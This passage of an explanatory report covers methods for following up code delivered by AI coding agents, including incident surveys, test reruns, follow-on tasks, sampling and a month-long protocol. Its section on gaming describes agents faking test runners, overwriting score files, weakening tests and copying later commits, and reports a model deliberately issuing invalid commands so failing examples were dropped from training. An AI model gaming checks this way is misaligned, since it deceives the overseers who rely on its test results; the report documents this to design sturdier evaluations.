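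Of these managers, 94% rated AI code as better than human code, but 78% reported more production incidents over the past 12 months, and 86% said senior engineers spent more time fixing code. About 82% reported at least one production problem from AI code in the past six months. Roughly three in ten organisations were affected by each of the following: failed connections between systems, compliance problems, corrupted or missing data, and new security vulnerabilities.

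New Relic published chart headings but not the survey questions, so it is unclear what respondents counted as an incident or how they decided that AI code had caused it. The chart of rising incidents has the heading of a different chart, about code that needs rework.

High ratings and more incidents, which New Relic calls a contradiction, could both be true because companies release more code. If a company doubles its number of changes and each change is 20% less likely to cause an incident, incidents rise by 60%.

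The report also states that AI code causes 1.7 times as many critical runtime issues as human code. New Relic links this figure, which doesn't come from the survey, to a white paper by CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* attributes it to the New Relic study, so readers could easily mistake it for a second, independent finding.

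Undo, which sells recordings of program runs to help people and agents find faults, sponsored a survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports the main finding, which is that agents have sped up writing code, but debugging, understanding and maintaining it have become the bottleneck. Undo's *Bring Runtime Context to Your Coding Agent* cites data from 300 engineering leaders, probably from the same survey.

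*Why coding agents aren't delivering the promised gains for engineering*, by Undo co-founder Law, gives figures that presumably come from the same survey, though the article names no source and quotes no questions. It reports that 79% of engineering leaders see no faster release cycles, and that in 93% of organisations an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of a fault. The second figure seems to count organisations where this happened at least once, so a low error rate could produce it. If an organisation used AI to investigate 100 faults, an error rate of 2.6% would give it a 93% chance of at least one wrong diagnosis.

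Surveys like these can show which kinds of failure occur and which ones managers worry about. A researcher could use New Relic's list to decide what to test for, such as slow data corruption. A manager's estimate of a trend is weaker evidence, because managers may hear about every serious outage but not about the changes that worked. Random sampling error would be about 6 percentage points for the 78% figure, but the choice of respondents and the wording of the questions could cause larger errors.

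### Incidents without a denominator

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of changes that could have failed. Incident reports and surveys supply only the failures. An agent's harmless change doesn't lead to an outage, meeting or article, so it is rarely counted.

New Relic's 82% could result from very different failure rates per change. If every organisation had deployed 100 AI-written changes in the six months, a rate of about 1.7% would produce it. With 1,000 changes each, a rate of 0.17% would be enough.

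The 82% also doesn't show that AI code is less reliable than human code. Two-thirds of the managers put the share of AI code between 51% and 75%. Suppose the share is 63%, AI code is as reliable as human code, and an organisation has two incidents in six months. The chance that AI code caused at least one of them is 1 − 0.37², or 86%.

If a company knows the AI share of both its incidents (q) and its changes (s), it can compare the two failure rates:

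AI failure rate / human failure rate = [q / (1 − q)] / [s / (1 − s)]

Suppose AI-written changes cause 60% of incidents. If AI-written changes make up 40% of all changes, they fail 2.25 times as often as human changes. If they make up 75%, they fail half as often.

To estimate s, the company could draw a random sample from all the changes it deployed in the same period and check how many an agent wrote, rather than examine every harmless change. Sampling within the same service and week would make the comparison fairer, since agents may work on less critical systems. The company would also have to find the change that caused each incident, which is hardest for slow failures because many other changes may have followed before the failure appears.

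## Proposals for follow-up checks and longer evaluations

A planned follow-up starts from a list of deliveries instead of a list of incidents, so nobody has to reconstruct the denominator afterwards. The evaluator still has to choose what to do with each delivery. Researchers have tried five main designs:

| Design | Failures it catches | Failures it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun all earlier tests | Regressions that a test covers | Faults in untested behaviour | A little computing time |
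| Run tests from the project's later history | Faults and gaps that developers later ran into | Faults that nobody noticed | Getting old versions to run |
| Set undisclosed follow-on tasks | Wrong assumptions, code that is hard to extend | Trouble in code that the tasks don't touch | Writing the tasks and running an agent on each |
| Ask a fresh reviewer | Unrequested changes, risky permissions | Faults that need a running system to appear | Skilled people's time |
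| Check 30, 90 and 180 days after merging | Failures that real users and maintainers meet | Dormant faults and quiet repairs | Waiting |

### Old tests and later tests

Rerunning earlier tests is the design that takes the least effort. Orlanski and colleagues do this at every checkpoint of SlopCodeBench, and Zeng and colleagues at most steps of Multi-step SWE. Pan and colleagues recommend that ordinary teams run the tests of earlier tasks after every agent change, not only the tests for the current task. In their data, code that failed earlier tests accounted for the whole strict loss, so a team with little time should probably start by rerunning those tests. Someone has to retire tests when a requirement changes, or a correct update will count as a regression.

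The design works less well if an agent wrote the earlier tests. Suppose an agent's discount function rounds the wrong way, and the agent writes a test that uses the function's output as the expected result. The test passes on each rerun until somebody fixes the fault, and then it fails. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) calls these fault-enforcing tests. The researchers plant a fault in one pull request and follow the tests through later ones, because a project that keeps merging such tests can accumulate several faults that its tests would fail without.

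Agents' tests are good at catching a known bug when it returns. In *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026), undoing the original fix made 288 of 298 Claude-written tests fail, as they should. The rate was about the same for tests in Django and pandas, two large Python projects. But passing AI-generated tests is weak evidence that a new patch is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that 50 of 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed such tests but failed the withheld tests, as did 58 of 176 by GPT-4o. Both models are old, so the rates may well be lower now.

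Tests from a project's later history include checks that developers added after running into trouble. Chen and colleagues used such tests to build SWE-CI. Most of the work was getting old code to run. They searched 4,923 repositories, found 8,311 pairs of versions, got 1,458 pairs working and kept 100. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) applies the idea to single faults by running the same tests on the version that introduced a fault and the version that fixed it. Because the two versions may need different supporting software, a change in the result doesn't prove that the fix repaired that fault, so the system also compares the causes of failure.

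An evaluator can use this design only on old tasks, because work delivered today has no later history yet. The evaluator has to assume that the agent behaves the same way on new tasks.

### Follow-on tasks and reviewers

A follow-on task can expose a wrong assumption that no existing test covers, such as the disabled menu option in the experiment by Patel and colleagues. The task gives no information about code it doesn't touch. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks were functionally independent of the earlier ones, so they could reveal breakage but could not show much about how easy the earlier work was to extend.

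The tasks should also be private. Patel and colleagues use issues from public benchmarks, which saves them from writing new ones, but a model may have been trained on those issues. Private tasks take expert time to write and check. Pan and colleagues drew on real project history but still had to write new tests for 108 of their 300 tasks, and two outside reviewers checked every instruction against its tests.

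A fresh reviewer is a person or agent who took no part in the work. METR used maintainers in this role. A fresh reviewer can notice problems nobody thought to test for, such as an access key in an uploaded file or an overly broad permission. The reviewer should start by asking what could break in production, since asking this was what improved the results in Vagabond Research's trials. Pan and colleagues advise against spending review effort on style.

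Even thorough review can miss regressions, as Bun's port to Rust showed. Human reviewers are also scarce. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Copilot's pull requests received an average of 3.6 human reviews each, and Claude Code's, which were much larger, waited a median of 12.6 hours for their first.

### Checks after 30, 90 and 180 days

Scheduled checks show what happened to code in actual use. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes within 30 days of merging, and *Not All Agents Are Equal* uses 90 days. Xia and Miller report 180-day figures from a year of observation. Rahman and colleagues mention a much shorter study, which checked lines after three days, one week and three weeks.

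The 90-day study took little effort because it relied on automated queries to GitHub. To limit the number of queries, it followed only the file each pull request changed most, and it recognised reverts by their commit messages. It therefore misses problems in other files, as well as rewrites that maintainers did not label as reverts.

The method can also overcount failures, because a revert that touches the file may undo somebody else's change. This could partly explain why the revert rates look so high, at 11.5% for human pull requests and 14.5% for Devin's. In the 30-day study, only 2.34% of human merges had a verified fix. A simple scheduled check is probably best used to decide which cases deserve a closer look.

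### Two-stage sampling

Following up every delivery in full usually takes too much work, but following up only the suspicious ones misses failures among the rest. In two-stage sampling, a quick check sorts all the deliveries into two groups, and the evaluator then follows up a random sample from each.

Suppose a cheap check flags 200 of 1,000 deliveries. The evaluator follows up 50 flagged and 50 unflagged cases:

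| Group | Deliveries | Followed up | Failures found | Failure rate | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 80 |
| Unflagged | 800 | 50 | 2 | 4% | 32 |

The estimated failure rate is

(200 × 0.40 + 800 × 0.04) / 1,000 = 11.2%

Counting only the flagged cases gives 80 failures in 1,000 deliveries, or 8%, which leaves out more than a quarter of the estimated failures. Pooling the 100 followed-up cases gives 22%, which is far too high because flagged deliveries make up half the sample but only a fifth of all deliveries.

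The standard error is

√(0.2² × 0.40 × 0.60 / 50 + 0.8² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 50)

or about 2.6 percentage points, so a rough 95% interval runs from 6% to 16%. A simple random sample would need about 146 follow-ups to reach the same precision. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, where each failure found represents 16 deliveries. One more would have raised the estimate to 12.8%. The evaluator also has to choose the cases at random within each group. If reviewers pick the unflagged cases that look interesting, the 4% no longer describes the other 750.

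Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used half of this design. Their initial filter flagged 1,032 of 4,505 agent merges, and a closer check confirmed fixes for 203. They did not sample the 3,473 unflagged merges. If 1% of those had needed a fix that the filter missed, for instance in a different file, the share of all merges needing a fix would rise from 4.5% to 5.3%.

### What longer evaluations cost

Most software teams could afford to run SlopCodeBench. One full pass with GPT-5.5 cost about $296, or $1.51 for each of the 196 checkpoints. Across the 15 models, the cost ranged from $37 to $621. GPT-5.5 took an average of six minutes per checkpoint, so its pass used about 20 hours of agent time.

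Multi-step SWE is much larger. It allows two hours for 471 of its steps, three hours for 56 and four hours for 47:

471 × 2 + 56 × 3 + 47 × 4 = 1,298 agent-hours

Four attempts at every task could therefore take up to 5,192 agent-hours per model, though agents spent a median of only 45 minutes on each step after the first. Tasks can run in parallel, but the steps within a task can't, and the longest task has a budget of 60 hours. SWE-CI also takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues used more than 10 billion tokens to test 20 models, or about 500 million per model.

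To save money, Patel and colleagues ran each combination of model and starting code once per task. This is sensible for estimating an average gap, because running a new task usually adds more information than repeating an old one.

Human follow-up can easily cost more than computing. If each of the 100 cases in the sampling example takes two hours at $100 an hour, the total is $20,000, enough for 67 passes of SlopCodeBench with GPT-5.5.

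### How long to wait, and who does the next task

A team can choose its horizon from its own records. It can take its last 50 bug fixes, find when each fault entered the code, and calculate what share a 30-day or 90-day check would have caught. Fixed dates also affect the choice. If the software produces a quarterly report, the horizon has to include the end of a quarter, unless the evaluator advances a simulated clock.

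Rahman and colleagues list the observation window among the choices that researchers have to make in every study of merged code. Such a choice can change which model looks best. When Chen and colleagues gave later rounds more weight in EvoScore, the MiniMax, GPT and DeepSeek models fell in the ranking, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen rose. Evaluators should therefore set the observation window before seeing any results.

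The result also depends on the successor, whoever does the next task. Pan and colleagues always had a system continue from its own work, so their results don't cover code that passes from one agent to another. Patel and colleagues left out human successors because including them would have meant recruiting many developers.

A very capable successor can succeed even when the code has problems. In BOBA, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded almost every time from either starting point, which left little room to detect a difference. A very weak successor would fail whatever the code was like. It seems best to use the agent or person who will maintain the code, and to add a somewhat weaker agent that is more likely to struggle. It also helps to measure effort, as Deng and colleagues do by comparing how many turns an agent needs to reach the same milestone in a continuous run and in isolation. They attribute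 the extra turns to rework.

### Will better agents repair today's debt?

One argument against all this effort is that next year's agents will clean up this year's code for very little money. The premise is reasonable. In SWE-CI, the gains between successive models were markedly larger for the most recent ones. Claude also needed only 11 days to port Bun. If repairs are getting cheaper, waiting a year pays when

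12 × (monthly cost of the debt) < (cost of repair now) − (cost of repair in a year)

If a repair costs $1,000 now but would cost $500 in a year, waiting saves money as long as the debt costs less than about $42 a month. The argument for waiting works well for an untidy script that nobody opens, because leaving it untidy costs nothing.

It works less well for faults, because an agent has to notice a fault before repairing it. In SWE-Maintain, agents almost never repaired the failures they inherited.

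That doesn't show that agents can't make the repairs, since they couldn't see the failing tests. In BOBA, agents that repaired a mistake first had no further trouble from it. It is therefore plausible that future repairs will take little effort if somebody keeps a record of what the code should do, as Bun did with its test suite. Without such a record, a better agent inherits code that looks finished, and the agents in SWE-Residual tended to accept such code as it was.

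Even a better model couldn't undo some of the damage. A future agent could rewrite a faulty discount function, but it couldn't take back the wrong invoices or a leaked password. To test whether newer agents would repair ordinary faults, a researcher could give a new agent faulty code from a much older one, along with a routine request and no hint that anything was wrong.

### Gaming the follow-up

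If a lab trains its agents on a follow-up check, or customers use one to choose between agents, the check may start rewarding tricks for passing it instead of code that keeps working.

The simplest way for an agent to cheat is to know the follow-on task in advance. A repository's history may contain the commits that the evaluator took the task from. *WideSWE* (2026), a benchmark of changes that span several repositories, avoids this by using copies that predate the changes it tests. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, distinguishes reading an old commit to find out when something broke, which is normal debugging, from reading and using a later commit about the same issue, which is copying the answer. Zeng and colleagues also alter public tests, for example by changing account balances in the Ethereum tests, so that memorised answers don't work.

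An agent can also weaken the tests. Whether a change does so is hard to judge because honest work often requires changes to tests, such as a new expected output for a new feature. *FrogNano* treats a change as weakening if it removes checks, accepts a wider range of outputs or hides a regression. *WideSWE* makes most of these edits harmless by supplying the evaluator's tests separately and applying the agent's changes to a clean copy of the code.

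Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders to find further weaknesses. In one attack, a background process overwrote the file that held the score. In another, a fake test runner reported every test as passed. In a task to speed up an encryption library, stored answers made one function appear 194 times as fast, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The researchers blocked these attacks before testing any models.

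*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor's Composer model found two ways to avoid penalties when it was trained on reactions from users. The developers discarded training examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. An agent could exploit a follow-up study in the same way if the study drops the cases it can't score. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write.

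Scheduled checks have a similar weakness. If an agent puts a repair inside a pull request labelled as a new feature, a search for fixes will miss it. Two-stage sampling offers some protection because it gives some unflagged cases a full follow-up, whatever their labels.

### Training on later outcomes

A few developers have started to use later outcomes as a training signal, but so far the delays are short or simulated. Jackson and colleagues could release a new version of Composer every five hours, and in a live comparison the share of its edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%. But users usually responded within an hour, so slow failures would not have affected the training. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings given after a simulated purchase. In a study with 200 people, the regret rate was 23%, compared with 64% for a chatbot trained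 on immediate ratings, although people were about equally satisfied with both before they learned the outcome. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a coding agent with a rule that requires no waiting, setting the reward to zero if the agent breaks any test of existing behaviour. Their model improved on new sets of tasks, but the experiment doesn't show how much this rule contributed. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), developers still use user feedback largely passively when training coding agents, by extracting it from old logs.

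### A protocol for a decision within a month

Suppose a team merges 200 changes a month from one agent and has 30 days to decide whether to replace it with a newer one. It could proceed as follows:

1. On days 1 to 3, the team writes down its decision rule. It picks 40 past changes from its own repository, each followed by two separate changes to the same code. For each one, it prepares a copy of the repository from just before the change, with no later history.
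2. On days 4 to 8, both agents attempt the 40 tasks. The team runs all the earlier tests, plus relevant tests that it added later, from a copy that the agents can't edit.
3. On days 9 to 14, the newer agent attempts the two follow-on tasks for each change, in new sessions. It starts from the old agent's code, from its own code and from the team's original code.
4. On days 9 to 20, two developers review 20 deliveries from each agent without knowing which agent wrote them. They look for anything that could break in production, compare the system's state before and after, and advance a simulated clock by 90 days.
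5. On days 15 to 27, the team takes the old agent's 600 merges from three to six months ago, which already have at least 90 days of history. A cheap check flags the suspicious ones, and the team fully follows up 30 flagged and 30 unflagged merges.
6. On day 28, the team rejects the newer agent if its code breaks clearly more earlier tests, lowers success on the follow-on tasks by 12 points or more, or causes a serious problem that the old agent's code does not. Otherwise it adopts the agent for low-risk work and checks its merges after 30, 90 and 180 days.

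Steps 2 and 3 require 320 agent runs. At the SlopCodeBench prices for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, these runs would cost about $500 to $1,000, though runs on a large repository would cost more. Step 5 measures the old agent's rate of slow failures and shows whether the cheap check predicts them.

The 12-point threshold reflects the small sample of 80 pairs of follow-on results for the two agents. If 20 pairs have different outcomes, the standard error is about 5.6 points, so the team could not reliably detect a gap much smaller than 12 points.

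The protocol would not measure how the newer agent's code fares with real users over several months. Two follow-on tasks are also too few to reveal a design that becomes a burden after 50 changes. The protocol could easily miss rare disasters. Even if none of the newer agent's 40 deliveries caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 7%. The team also would not learn how well its own developers will understand the code when they have to change it.
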